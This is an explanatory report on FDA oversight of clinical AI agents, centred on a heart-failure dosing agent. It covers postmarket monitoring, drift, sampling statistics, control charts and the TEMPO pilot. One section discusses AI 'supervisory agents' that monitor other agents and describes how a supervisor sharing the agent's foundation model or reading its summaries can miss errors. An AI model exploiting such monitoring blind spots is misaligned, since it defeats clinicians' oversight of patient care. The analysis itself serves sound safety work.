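Finding a decline in performance that no patient or nurse reports requires routine checks of the agent's work while it is treating people. No general rule requires this monitoring, though the FDA has recommended it in draft guidance, asked the public how companies do it, and discussed it again for generative AI devices.

### What is required and what the FDA has only suggested

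The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices over their lifecycle, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, encourages a manufacturer to include a performance monitoring plan in its application. The plan would explain how the company will collect and analyse performance data, look for the causes of any decline, release corrections and tell users about them. According to RAPS, one group commenting on the draft objected that it "encourages, but does not require" monitoring and does not clearly outline mechanisms such as periodic reports or outside audits.

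The guidance was still a draft in autumn 2026, and even the final version would not be binding.

| Activity | Status |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback, handling complaints and reporting certain harms | Required |
| Measuring clinical performance after launch | Required only if the FDA demands it for a particular device or device type, for example through special controls |
| Monitoring steps in an authorised change plan | Required when the manufacturer uses the plan |
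| A performance monitoring plan in the application | Recommended in draft guidance |
| Repeat benchmarking, sampled clinician review and drift detection | Discussed in August 2026, with no policy proposed |

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025) also asked how companies and hospitals measure AI devices in practice. It covered performance measures, data sources, what triggers a closer look, and the balance between human and automated review. The agency was most interested in methods already used at scale in clinics. It noted that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on previously collected data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions in a hospital change.

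The FDA received more than 100 comments, and device companies mostly opposed new requirements. The trade group AdvaMed warned that "duplicative or prescriptive" rules could harm safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reported. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) listed the quality-system clauses that already cover feedback, complaints, faulty products and improvement, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. These clauses require a company to act on what it learns but let it decide whether to measure clinical accuracy.

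MDMA also suggested that locked models, which do not change by themselves, may carry less risk and need no monitoring after launch. This argument is weak because patients and hospitals change even when the model doesn't. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) counted the alerts from a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the weeks after the first COVID-19 cases, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020. The count shows how quickly a locked model can start behaving differently, but not how much its accuracy fell, since the remaining patients were sicker and some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

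A more persuasive objection to universal monitoring is that much of it would be wasted. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025), a think-tank paper, proposes concentrating monitoring on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and leaving the rest to general safety processes. The heart-failure agent would meet both criteria.

### Three ways to check a device

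The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper describes three possible components of a monitoring programme, which Crowell & Moring set out. Each component detects different problems, so an agent would probably need all three.

Periodic re-benchmarking repeats the pre-authorisation tests and compares the results with preset thresholds. It can detect a change in the agent, such as one caused by a supplier's update, but not a change in the patients, because the test cases stay the same. An agent could pass every quarterly test while the clinic's new patients, who are older and take more drugs, receive worse advice.

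In sampled review, clinicians examine some of the device's real inputs and outputs. Innolitics reports that the reviewers would be independent. Members of the FDA's advisory committee suggested periodic review of chat transcripts as early as their November 2024 meeting, according to RAPS. Sampled review is the most direct way to find bad decisions, but clinicians' time limits how many cases they can review.

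Drift detection is a continuous statistical check for changes in the patients, the data or the underlying model. A computer can run it on every action at little cost. It usually shows only that something has changed, so a person still has to find out whether the change matters.

### How performance drifts

Drift is a change in a device's performance over time, though people also use the word for the causes of that change. The FDA treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as synonyms. Statisticians usually distinguish them, which is useful because different checks detect them.

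| What changes | Example for the heart-failure agent | Check most likely to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs (data drift) | A clinic hands out new scales that read a kilogram heavy | Compare this month's weights with earlier ones |
| The right response to the same inputs (concept drift) | A new drug makes a small weight gain less worrying | Clinician review against current guidelines |
| The model or its settings | The supplier alters a safety filter | Re-benchmarking |
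| The users | Nurses stop reading the agent's notes before approving doses | Time spent on each approval, and planted errors |

Concept drift is the hardest of these to detect automatically. After the new drug arrives, the weights, messages and blood results may all look normal, and the agent may respond to them exactly as it did last year. Only somebody who knows that the correct treatment has changed would see the error.

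A simple check for data drift compares the distribution of recent data with an earlier one. For example, the developer records the share of morning weights that rose by more than a kilogram overnight during the first three months of use. If that share was 3% and suddenly reaches 9% at one clinic, the software alerts the developer. The clinic may have new scales or may have just enrolled a group of very sick patients. The check should also count missing data, because if an agent stops receiving potassium results from one laboratory, its patients could appear very stable.

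The more checks a developer runs, the more false alarms it will get. A developer that tests 50 measurements every week, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, should expect about one false alarm every two weeks. Staff who investigate several alarms and find nothing will start to ignore them. The developer would do better to choose a few measurements closely tied to harm, such as failed laboratory imports and doses at the top of the allowed range.

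### Why the right answer is late or distorted

Clinicians can compare a radiology program's answer with a biopsy a week later, but it is much harder to establish whether a dose was right. A patient who gets too much diuretic may faint within days, but gradual kidney damage could take months to show in blood tests. By then the developer may have changed the prompt several times, so the result would apply to a version no longer in use.

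The agent's own actions also distort the evidence. Suppose it warns that 100 patients are getting worse, and 40 of them would go into hospital within a month if nobody acted. The agent raises their doses, which keeps 20 of the 40 out of hospital. The records now show 20 admissions after 100 warnings, so the warnings look half as accurate as they were. A developer that retrained the agent on these records could teach it that rising weight is less dangerous than it is.

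Some mistakes leave no record. If the agent wrongly concludes that a patient's potassium is fine, it orders no test, so there is no result to contradict it. A health system could find such mistakes by testing a small random group of patients regardless of what the agent recommends. Blood tests carry little risk, so this is much easier to justify than withholding treatment at random. The health system could also introduce the agent at different clinics in a random order and compare the clinics that have it with those still waiting.

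For routine monitoring, clinicians can judge each of the agent's decisions on the information available at the time, without knowing what happened to the patient. This gives results within days, but it measures whether the reviewers agree with the agent, and they may share its mistakes. A developer therefore also needs outcome data, even if the data arrive late.

Patients have suggested other outcomes to count. According to MedTech Dive, Andrea Downing, co-founder of the patient rights group the Light Collective, told the FDA that people experience a faulty device as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care changed. Few of these would appear in an injury report. An agent's developer could fairly easily count the visits and tests that follow its actions, and could ask patients whether they understood a dose change.

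### What the log has to record

A reviewer who sees only the final dose cannot tell whether the agent read the right blood test. The FDA has not specified what an agent's log must contain. For the heart-failure agent, a reviewer would need at least:

- the versions of the agent's software, the supplier's model, the prompt and the safety filters;
- every input as it arrived, including the original laboratory report and the time of each reading;
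- the documents the agent retrieved, in the edition it used;
- every request to another program and the reply, including errors and repeated attempts;
- the summaries and plans that the agent passed from one step to the next;
- each action it proposed, the rule or person that allowed or blocked it, and what the patient actually received.

The original inputs are the most important part of the log, because the agent's summary of them may already contain the mistake. The log also has to preserve the patient's record as it was at the time of the decision. If a laboratory corrects a result the next day, the updated record may make a reasonable decision look careless.

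The model's explanation of its reasoning is worth keeping because it can suggest what to investigate, but the record of which documents it opened and which numbers it sent to the dose calculator is better evidence.

Reviewers should see whole sequences as well as isolated actions. For example, an agent may misread a patient's weight and then take four actions that follow correctly from the wrong value. A reviewer who sees only one of these five actions, chosen at random, has a four in five chance of seeing one that looks fine on its own. Sampling whole sequences solves this, but errors in the same sequence tend to occur together, so 80 sequences of five actions give less statistical information than 400 unrelated actions.

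### Reviewing 1% of 40,000 actions

Suppose the heart-failure agent takes 40,000 actions a month and clinicians review a random 1% of them, or 400. The agent normally makes an error in 0.5% of its actions, so reviewers should find about two errors a month. Then a change in the laboratory's reports doubles the error rate to 1%. The agent now makes 200 extra errors a month, but reviewers should find only about two more.

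Two extra errors in a month are hard to distinguish from chance. If errors are independent, the number found in a month approximately follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of finding *k* errors when the average is *λ* is e^(−*λ*)*λ*^*k*/*k*!. With an average of two errors a month, an alarm set at four would give a false alarm about once every seven months. If the average doubled to four, the alarm would miss the change in its first month about 43% of the time.

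Raising the threshold to five reduces false alarms but misses more real changes, and only a larger sample reduces both kinds of error. The table is based on a clinician needing three minutes for each action, which is optimistic for complicated ones.

| Sample | Errors expected before and after doubling | Alarm at | False alarms | Doubling caught in a given month | Clinician hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
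| 1% (400 actions) | 2 and 4 | 4 | 14% of months | 57% | 20 |
| 1% (400 actions) | 2 and 4 | 5 | 5% | 37% | 20 |
| 5% (2,000 actions) | 10 and 20 | 16 | 5% | 84% | 100 |
| 10% (4,000 actions) | 20 and 40 | 28 | 5% | 98% | 200 |

These figures also assume that clinicians recognise every error they review. If they recognise only 80%, the alarm set at four errors detects the doubling in about 40% of months instead of 57%.

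A developer can find more errors in the same 20 hours by having clinicians review riskier actions. Suppose 4,000 of the 40,000 actions are dose changes and replies to patients with symptoms, and these contain half of the 200 errors, an error rate of 2.5%. If clinicians spend all 400 reviews on this group, they should find about ten errors in a normal month and 20 if the error rate doubles. Finding as many with a random sample of all actions would take about 2,000 reviews, or 5% of the total.

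But nobody would then review the other 36,000 actions, where an agent might be sending appointment reminders that discourage patients from calling for help. A sensible compromise is to review 300 risky actions and 100 of the others. An alarm set at 13 errors in the risky group would sound falsely in about 4% of months and detect a doubling of the error rate in 73%. The 100 other reviews are too few to measure that group's error rate, but they might reveal an unexpected kind of error.

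Even the larger samples are likely to miss very rare, dangerous errors. If one error in 100 could put a patient in hospital, the agent normally makes two such errors a month. A random 1% sample would include one of them about every four years. The developer would need to check every action automatically for known dangers, such as a dose increase when potassium is low.

### A control chart for small changes

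A monthly alarm depends only on that month's errors. Reviewers might find three errors a month for three months without triggering it, even though the average had risen by half. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) control chart instead keeps a running score from month to month. For the random sample of 400, it would work as follows.

1. The developer sets a baseline from a period of acceptable performance, here two errors a month.
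2. It chooses a level it needs to detect, here four errors a month.
3. It picks a reference value between the two. The standard formula is the difference between the levels divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio, which gives 2/ln 2, or about 2.9. The developer rounds this to three.
4. Each month it adds the errors found to the previous score and subtracts three. If the result is below zero, the score becomes zero.
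5. It investigates when the score reaches four.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

In this example, the error rate rises in the fourth month and the alarm sounds in the seventh. If errors follow a Poisson distribution, this chart gives a false alarm about once every 85 months and takes a little over four months, on average, to detect a doubling of the error rate. A monthly threshold of six errors would give a false alarm every 60 months and take an average of 4.7 months to detect the doubling.

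The improvement is modest. If the agent's errors doubled for four months, it would make more than 800 extra mistakes. No chart can make up for a sample that contains so few errors, so the developer should use the chart with the risk-weighted sample, preferably every week.

If the agent was already making too many mistakes in the first months, a chart that uses those months as its baseline will show that rate as normal. The developer should therefore also set a maximum acceptable error rate, based on the evidence the FDA reviewed, and act if the agent exceeds it.

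As with a failed nightly test, the developer has to decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. For the heart-failure agent, clinicians could review another 2,000 actions within a few days while a nurse approves every dose change. If the extra reviews show a normal error rate, the agent can resume normal operation. Without such a rule, a developer might wait for another month's figures because suspending the agent is expensive.

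### Agents that supervise agents

Software could review all 40,000 actions. According to Hall Render, the FDA asks in the discussion paper whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could support monitoring, and recognises that somebody would have to evaluate those agents too.

The US government is funding a supervisory "overseer" for clinical agents through ADVOCATE, a four-year, $62.7 million programme that also funds UpDoc's heart-failure project. The programme is run by the federal health research agency ARPA-H, whose web page *ADVOCATE* describes clinical agents that adjust appointments, medication, diet and exercise by themselves, and an overseer that monitors them once they are in use. The overseer is meant to work for any disease. It should also let someone audit and control the agents without overburdening clinicians, according to EverGlade's *ARPA-H Launches ADVOCATE to Transform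 Cardiovascular Care with Agentic AI*, a consultancy's summary of the call for proposals.

Stanford University is building the overseer. ARPA-H describes three stages that use progressively more computing power. The software first filters for outliers, then applies fixed rules, and finally uses a "deep-research auditing agent" that gives a reason a person can inspect for its verdict on each claim. Starting with checks that need little computing power makes it practical to screen every action. However, an ordinary-looking mistake could fail to reach the auditing agent. For example, a moderate dose increase based on last month's kidney result is not an outlier and may not break any rule. Sending a random share of actions straight to the auditing agent would help show how often this happens.

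Even an imperfect supervisor could make monitoring far more sensitive. Suppose it catches 90% of the heart-failure agent's 200 monthly errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct actions. It would flag about 980 actions, of which 180 would be real errors. Clinicians could check them all in about 49 hours, whereas checking the random 1% sample takes 20 hours and finds two errors.

The supervisor would still miss 20 errors a month, and might miss many more of a kind it was not built to recognise. If the laboratory's new page layout confuses both the agent and its supervisor, the agent's errors could double while the number of flags hardly changes. The supervisor is more likely to miss these errors if it runs on the same foundation model as the agent, or if it reads the agent's summary instead of the original report.

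The best protection is for clinicians to keep reviewing a random 400 of the actions that the supervisor did not flag each month. They should normally find an error in this sample only about once every five months, because the supervisor has removed most errors. If the supervisor misses 200 new errors a month, they should find about two a month. A threshold of two or more errors in a month would give a false alarm in about 2% of normal months and detect the failure in about two-thirds of the months when it is present. Human review is more informative with the supervisor than without it, because errors among unflagged actions are normally so rare that two in a month are suspicious.

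Measuring a supervisor by its agreement with clinicians would be misleading. If only 0.5% of an agent's actions are wrong, a supervisor that approves everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 99.5% of the time. In 2024 Innolitics proposed that engineers and radiologists audit an AI grader of test results against acceptance rates above 95%, and that another model check the grader. That approach may suit a test set in which errors are common. Planted errors are a better test of a supervisor, as they are of an AI grader, and the developer should repeat that test whenever the supervisor's model changes.

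ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to independently assess ADVOCATE's technical performance and clinical outcomes. DCRI, Duke University's clinical research institute, leads a group that will evaluate the clinical agents and the agents that supervise them. Kaiser Permanente plans to test the agents in shadow mode and in randomised trials. The programme announced its teams only in September 2026, so it has yet to show that one agent can reliably supervise another in a clinic.

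### Who should do the monitoring

Hospitals want manufacturers to measure performance in use. The American Hospital Association (2025) told the FDA that vendors must be responsible for the continuing integrity of their tools, because hospitals find it hard to identify flaws in "black box" systems. It asked for standards that specify performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and what vendors must tell users. It also wanted the FDA to add reporting fields for an algorithm's stability and for differences between the training data and the patients a device serves. The American College of Surgeons took a similar position on responsibility.

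The hospitals have an interest in this answer because monitoring costs money, but the evidence supports their claim that many could not do the work. The association says rural hospitals and others that serve poorer communities may lack the staff, and that many have not deployed AI tools for this reason. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with high profit margins were more likely to have done so. Continuously monitoring an agent would take far more work than evaluating a model that returns a single score.

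The manufacturer also has more data than any one clinic. If 200 clinics share the heart-failure agent's 40,000 monthly actions equally, each has 200 actions and about one error a month. A clinic that reviewed 1% of its actions would check two a month and learn almost nothing. The manufacturer can pool the logs from every clinic, and only it can see most of the agent's internal steps.

However, pooling can hide a local failure. If one clinic's laboratory changes its reports and the agent starts making mistakes in 20% of actions there, that clinic has 40 errors a month instead of one. The error rate across all the clinics rises only from 0.5% to 0.6%, which is too small a change for the random sample to detect. The clinic's own staff would be much more likely to notice the problem. They also know about things the manufacturer never hears of, such as a patient's admission to another hospital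 or a new brand of scale.

It is therefore more realistic to split the work between the manufacturer and the clinic than to give it all to either one. The manufacturer should run the statistics, pay for the reviews and break the results down by clinic. The clinic should report changes in its equipment and procedures and share what happened to patients. A contract can require this, but a small practice will cooperate more readily if the software collects most of the information automatically.

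Both arrangements leave open who decides what counts as an error. A manufacturer that grades its own agent has a reason to call a doubtful dose acceptable, particularly when one more error would trigger an alarm. An outside group could draw the sample and judge the cases, much as the Johns Hopkins laboratory will for ADVOCATE. This would cost more and require access to patients' records, so it makes most sense for agents that can change treatment by themselves. Outside reviewers who worked for several manufacturers could also notice the same fault in different products built on one foundation model. In 2024, FDA advisers suggested a central database of errors, which would serve a similar purpose.

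The FDA has not chosen between these arrangements. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency asks in its discussion paper how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and standards bodies. Patients want to see the results, whoever produces them. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist who has a chronic illness, asked the FDA to ensure that patients know when AI is involved in their care and when a company updates the model. A manufacturer could meet much of that request by publishing the error rate and sample size for each version of an agent.

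## Accepting less evidence before marketing in return for monitoring after it

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA says it is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks by relying more on monitoring after launch. Innolitics thinks this could be the most influential idea in the paper. A company could leave some questions about an agent open at authorisation and answer them only later, with data from the first patients to use it.

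Arnold & Porter's lawyers say that in return for accepting less evidence before marketing, the FDA would want monitoring, re-evaluation and controls on changes. The agency can already decide how much evidence to ask for before launch, within the legal standard for each route to market. Its power to require continuous monitoring afterwards is less certain, so it could accept less evidence without getting the monitoring it expected in return.

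### What the law already allows

Since 1997, section 513 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required the FDA to consider, when reviewing an application for premarket approval (PMA), whether controls after marketing could reduce the effectiveness data it needs beforehand. Lenz points to FDA guidance on weighing benefits and risks in PMA and De Novo decisions, which indicates that postmarket data may allow the agency to authorise a device while questions about its effectiveness remain. In her experience, the FDA's device centre has been reluctant to accept postmarket data in place of some premarket evidence.

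This is one specialist's impression, not a count of decisions, but the reluctance would make sense. A company has a strong reason to finish a study when it wants authorisation, and much less reason once the device is on sale.

The existing basis may also be too narrow for agents. Both the 1997 provision and Lenz's account of the guidance concern doubts about a device's effectiveness, whereas the discussion paper refers to the whole balance of benefits and risks. For the heart-failure agent, the main unknown before launch would be how often it causes serious harm. Letting patients try a device that may injure them at an unknown rate is different from letting them try one that may not help them.

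The 510(k) route can already require little clinical evidence. UpDoc's insulin software reached the market without clinical testing, and its public summary describes no plan for monitoring performance. The FDA would gain from any monitoring of such a device and would have little premarket evidence to give up in return. Trading premarket evidence for monitoring matters more for new kinds of agent that have no predicate and would otherwise need a clinical study.

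### How the TEMPO pilot works

The FDA is already trying a version of this exchange. Its December 2025 notice, *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, invites companies to offer certain devices to patients before the agency has authorised them. The pilot depends on a payment scheme run by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

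Under that scheme, called ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), Medicare makes recurring payments to organisations that manage patients' chronic conditions, and the payments depend on measurable results. Medicare can remove organisations that fail to meet standards for quality, safety or outcomes, and it will publish each organisation's results, adjusted for how sick its patients were. The first group started in July 2026, according to the FDA.

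To join TEMPO, a manufacturer must have a finished or nearly finished device for use alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises. The device must target at least one of these groups of conditions:

- high blood pressure, abnormal blood fats, prediabetes, or obesity (including some people who are overweight);
- diabetes, chronic kidney disease or cardiovascular disease caused by clogged arteries;
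- chronic musculoskeletal pain;
- depression or anxiety.

The FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers for each group. The agency excludes devices that could pose a serious risk to patients' health, safety or welfare. The heart-failure agent would almost certainly not qualify, because heart failure is not on the list and a wrong diuretic dose can put someone in hospital.

Participants must be based in the United States. FDA's Q&A page *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* defines this as being a domestic entity with a federal tax number and keeping the required device records at a registered US facility. This definition may explain how Limbic, which MedTech Dive describes as London-based, could take part.

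Each company asks the FDA not to enforce particular requirements, and the two work out the conditions. A company can ask for relief from premarket authorisation and from the rules for investigational devices, which normally govern trials of unauthorised products. It can also ask for relief from the FDA's regulations on informed consent and ethics review boards. Participants would generally still have a compliant quality management system, although they can request exceptions. The FDA also generally expects them to register and list their devices.

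Relief from the consent and ethics rules is the most striking of these, since it removes protections that patients in an ordinary device trial would have. Medicare instead requires ACCESS organisations that use a TEMPO device to obtain enhanced consent from patients, according to the law firm Manatt's summary, *Access Unlocked Part 2*. Enhanced consent informs patients but does not replace an independent board that can refuse to let a study begin.

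### What participants report and how they leave

In return, companies have to collect data on how their devices perform in ordinary care and share it with the FDA. In its notice, the agency suggests that applicants provide a plan for collecting and analysing the data, performance goals, a statistical analysis plan and a schedule for seeking authorisation. They should also propose interim reports, perhaps every six months, on matters such as harms, newly discovered risks and progress against the schedule.

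The notice does not require a comparison group, which could make the results hard to interpret. People often start treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, and some would improve anyway. Suppose 45% of patients recover from depression within three months of starting to use a therapy agent. The agent helped one patient in 20 if 40% would have recovered without it, but one in four if only 20% would have. It would meet a performance goal of 40% in both cases.

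Linking payment to outcomes gives companies a reason to measure results, which is an advantage over most postmarket monitoring, but it also gives them a reason to make those results look good. A company might recruit patients who are likely to improve, or try harder to collect final questionnaires from those who are doing well. Medicare's adjustment for how sick patients are should reduce the effect of selective recruitment, but it would not make up for missing questionnaires.

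The FDA expects every participant to apply for authorisation eventually, using the pilot data and anything else the application needs. Taking part does not make a favourable decision more likely. According to *Staying on TEMPO*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the agency can narrow or withdraw its leniency if safety concerns arise or a company misses its milestones. The firm notes that the FDA has not defined in advance how long the leniency lasts or how much evidence a company needs.

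The leniency also covers only care under ACCESS, which limits how many people a bad device can reach. A company that sold the same unauthorised device to other patients for the same purpose would generally be breaking the law. The notice does not specify what happens to patients in the middle of treatment if their device has to leave the pilot.

### The first four participants

The FDA announced Dexcom as the first participant on 22 July 2026. Three more companies had joined by 21 August, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

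| Company and device | What it does | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom, Glucose Health Program | Tracks metabolism and diet, gives tailored guidance and helps screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes | Provides "AI insights"; whether these are generative is unclear |
| Cadence, HypertensionOS | Helps doctors and advanced practice nurses adjust blood pressure drugs | AI-assisted; clinicians manage the drugs |
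| Limbic, Unpacked | Delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone | A generative voice agent conducts the sessions, with clinician oversight |
| SonderMind, Adjunctive Care Application | A phone app for adults with depression or anxiety, used alongside therapy or medication | Unclear |

Limbic's product is the closest to an agent. It holds scheduled 20-minute therapy sessions by telephone, including by landline, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Clinicians review patients' progress and the content of sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over. The company told Fierce Healthcare that its application was more than 100 pages long and included nine peer-reviewed studies. Limbic says its products have supported 850,000 patients, but this total includes tools for intake and scheduling, so it provides little evidence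 of how safely a voice agent can deliver therapy.

Limbic's inclusion in the pilot is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of devices that pose a serious risk. Someone with depression may hint at suicide during a call, and an agent that misses the hint could contribute to a death. The FDA presumably thinks that clinicians' oversight and the restrictions on who can use the product reduce this risk enough. MedTech Dive reports that Unpacked is not for people with any of several specified conditions, and that SonderMind's app is not for people who are suicidal. But patients can become suicidal after they enrol, and a real-time alert protects them only if the software recognises the danger.

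Limbic has also set up its own medical group so that Medicare can pay it directly. The same company therefore makes the device, employs the clinicians who supervise it, collects the data and earns more if the patients improve. This may work well, since the company has a financial reason to fix a product that fails to help people. It also makes an outside check of the outcome data more valuable.

The pilot is too new to settle the wider question. A company that joined in July and reported every six months would send its first report in January 2027. The notice does not commit the FDA to publishing these reports. On its web page *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the FDA says it has not yet evaluated whether participants' devices are effective for the uses in the pilot.

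### The case for launching earlier

Premarket studies are usually too small to find rare errors. They also test one version of a product, often months before launch, and an agent's model or prompt may soon change. Innolitics argues that monitoring is better at finding errors because it continues throughout the product's life and can catch failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy adds that a premarket study can bankrupt a small company before it has earned anything. If the FDA accepted less evidence before marketing in return for monitoring, the company would pay for more of its evidence out of sales.

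Delay can also harm patients. Limbic's chief executive said in a statement reported by MedTech Dive that the company's service is meant to address a shortage of mental health professionals. If an agent works, people who go without treatment during a two-year trial miss out on its benefits, and that harm won't appear in injury reports.

Innolitics has a commercial interest in this argument, since it builds testing systems for device companies. It also weakens its case by saying that any serious manufacturer will monitor its device after launch anyway. If that is true, the FDA would give up premarket evidence in return for monitoring that would have happened without the exchange. The exchange is worthwhile for the agency only if it requires companies to do more monitoring than they would have chosen to do, or to share results they would have kept to themselves.

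Even with many patients, monitoring may take a long time to show how well a device handles rare events. Suppose a therapy agent treats 5,000 people and 50 of them have a suicidal crisis during treatment. Even if the agent recognises all 50, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 6% of crises (1 − 0.05^(1/50)). Before launch, the developer could test the agent on thousands of simulated crises without endangering anyone, although these would be less realistic.

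### The case against

When a device is authorised on less evidence, the first patients treated with it bear the risk. People in a clinical trial agree to take part in an experiment, an ethics board reviews the trial beforehand, and researchers can stop it if too many people are hurt. But a patient whose clinic has just bought an authorised device will reasonably assume that someone has already shown that it works.

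Removing a bad product can also be slow. A developer can switch off a cloud-based agent in minutes, but somebody first has to notice the harm, connect it to the agent and decide that it outweighs the benefit. The developer may dispute each step. The clinic may also have reassigned the nurses who used to do the work, so switching off the agent could leave patients without care.

TEMPO avoids part of this problem. Its participants have no authorisation for the FDA to revoke, so the agency can end the arrangement by no longer overlooking the lack of one. An ordinary authorisation has no expiry date, and withdrawing a PMA involves notice and an opportunity for a hearing. If the FDA applied the exchange to fully authorised agents, it would be harder to end than it is in the pilot.

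### How fast a harmful agent would have to be stopped

The case for authorising a device early depends heavily on how quickly the FDA can withdraw it if it proves harmful. Suppose the heart-failure agent will treat 10,000 patients, and will prevent 200 hospital admissions a year if it works but cause 200 if it doesn't. The FDA could require a one-year study that would reliably show whether the agent works, or it could authorise the agent now and withdraw it if monitoring shows harm.

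If the agent has a chance *p* of working, an early launch is expected to prevent 600*p* admissions over the first three years and cause 200(1 − *p*)*t*, where *t* is the number of years it takes to stop a harmful agent. If a study comes first, a working agent has only two years to help and a harmful one never launches, so the policy is expected to prevent 400*p* admissions and cause none. The two policies have the same expected net benefit when *t* = *p*/(1 − *p*).

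| Chance that the agent works | An early launch is better if a harmful agent can be stopped within |
|---|---|
| 90% | Any time in the three years |
| 70% | 2 years 4 months |
| 50% | 1 year |
| 30% | 5 months |

The figures are invented, and the calculation ignores patients harmed during the study. It also assumes that preventing one admission makes up for causing another, which many people would reject. Giving more weight to the admissions an agent causes would shorten every deadline in the table. But the general result is useful: the less the FDA knows about an agent at launch, the faster it must be able to find out that the agent is harmful and remove it.

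This counts against broadly accepting less evidence before marketing in return for later monitoring under the FDA's current powers. When the FDA orders surveillance under section 522, the manufacturer has up to 15 months to begin it. At even odds, the deadline would already have passed.

### The record of required studies

The FDA has long asked for evidence after launch, mostly about implants and other hardware. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the resulting studies in 2015. It found that the FDA had ordered 313 post-approval studies since 2007 as conditions of premarket approval. About a fifth were complete and most of the others were still running. The FDA had also ordered 392 surveillance studies under section 522 since 2008, of which about 2% were complete and nearly nine in ten were inactive.

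These figures show that an order for a study often produces no answer for years, but they overstate the problem. A study ordered in 2014 to follow patients for five years could not have finished by 2015, and "inactive" includes studies that companies combined with other studies or no longer needed because the product had left the market. The figures are also more than a decade old.

Slow study results would be a bigger problem for an agent than for an artificial hip. If the developer changes the foundation model once a year, a four-year study will mostly describe versions that patients no longer use. However, the developer should find it much easier to complete a review of the agent's decisions, because the agent records its work every day. Researchers following a hip implant have to persuade patients to come back for examinations. Finding out what happened to an agent's patients will remain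 difficult, because the records of their outcomes belong to hospitals and laboratories.

The recall record offers support both for and against accepting less evidence before marketing. Many recalls of AI devices come soon after clearance, which suggests that ordinary review misses problems that early use reveals. But Lee and colleagues found a higher recall rate among devices without reported clinical validation, so testing before launch seems to prevent some of those problems.

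A narrower exchange would be easier to defend. The developer of the heart-failure agent could leave some questions until after launch, such as how often very rare errors occur and whether performance varies between clinics. But it should be required to test before launch whether the agent stays within its dose limits, detects a failed laboratory import and recognises severe breathlessness, because simulations can test all of these without risk to patients.

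The FDA could also limit how many patients are exposed while the uncertainty lasts. Suppose the agent seriously harms one patient in 200 each year. If 10,000 people start using it at once, it will harm about 25 in six months. If the first six months are limited to 500 patients and the next six to 2,000, it will harm about six people in the whole year. The chance of at least one serious harm is 71% in the first stage and 99% in the second. The developer would therefore have a warning before the full launch, if someone recognises the agent as the cause.

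Such a scheme would need an end date to be credible. If permission to expand lapsed unless the company produced its data, the company would have the same reason to finish the study as it has before authorisation. Lenz thinks postmarket control may require new legal powers, and the power to grant authorisations that expire is an obvious candidate.

### What the commenters disagree about

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper. The main groups disagree about whether monitoring should be compulsory, who should do it and what companies should get in return, but hardly any oppose it in principle.

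Business groups want requirements to depend on risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers, model developers and health systems among others, asked the FDA to match both premarket evidence and postmarket controls to a device's intended use. It warned that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay useful products or discourage investment. Companies differ on how much they need from the agency. Elad Walach, chief executive of Aidoc, told MedTech Dive that guidance specific to generative AI would be helpful but not critical. Sharif Vakili of UpDoc said that without leadership from the FDA, companies would face a patchwork of rules, or a backlash after bad actors cause harm.

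Clinicians and hospitals mostly want developers to be responsible for monitoring, and many provider groups have told the FDA so. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still looser than they should be. She thinks vendors should ensure that their products keep working, but in her experience "that's not always happening". She also thinks hospitals still have to vet the tools and use them responsibly.

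Some patient advocates are worried about products that this exchange would not cover. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. A company that has never applied for authorisation has not submitted premarket evidence, so the FDA cannot agree to accept less of it in return for monitoring.

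The divisions were much the same in 2025, when the FDA asked for comments on measuring AI devices in use. According to Healthcare Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting after launch, while device companies opposed new requirements.

The companies' position is hard to reconcile with this exchange. A company can reasonably argue for keeping current premarket requirements and adding no monitoring duties, or for less testing before launch and binding duties afterwards. If it asks for less testing and also opposes new duties, it is asking the FDA to accept more uncertainty without getting anything in return. Hospitals have a similar choice, because a manufacturer cannot find out what happened to patients unless clinics share their records.

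## Where FDA authority meets state licensing and hospital-built systems

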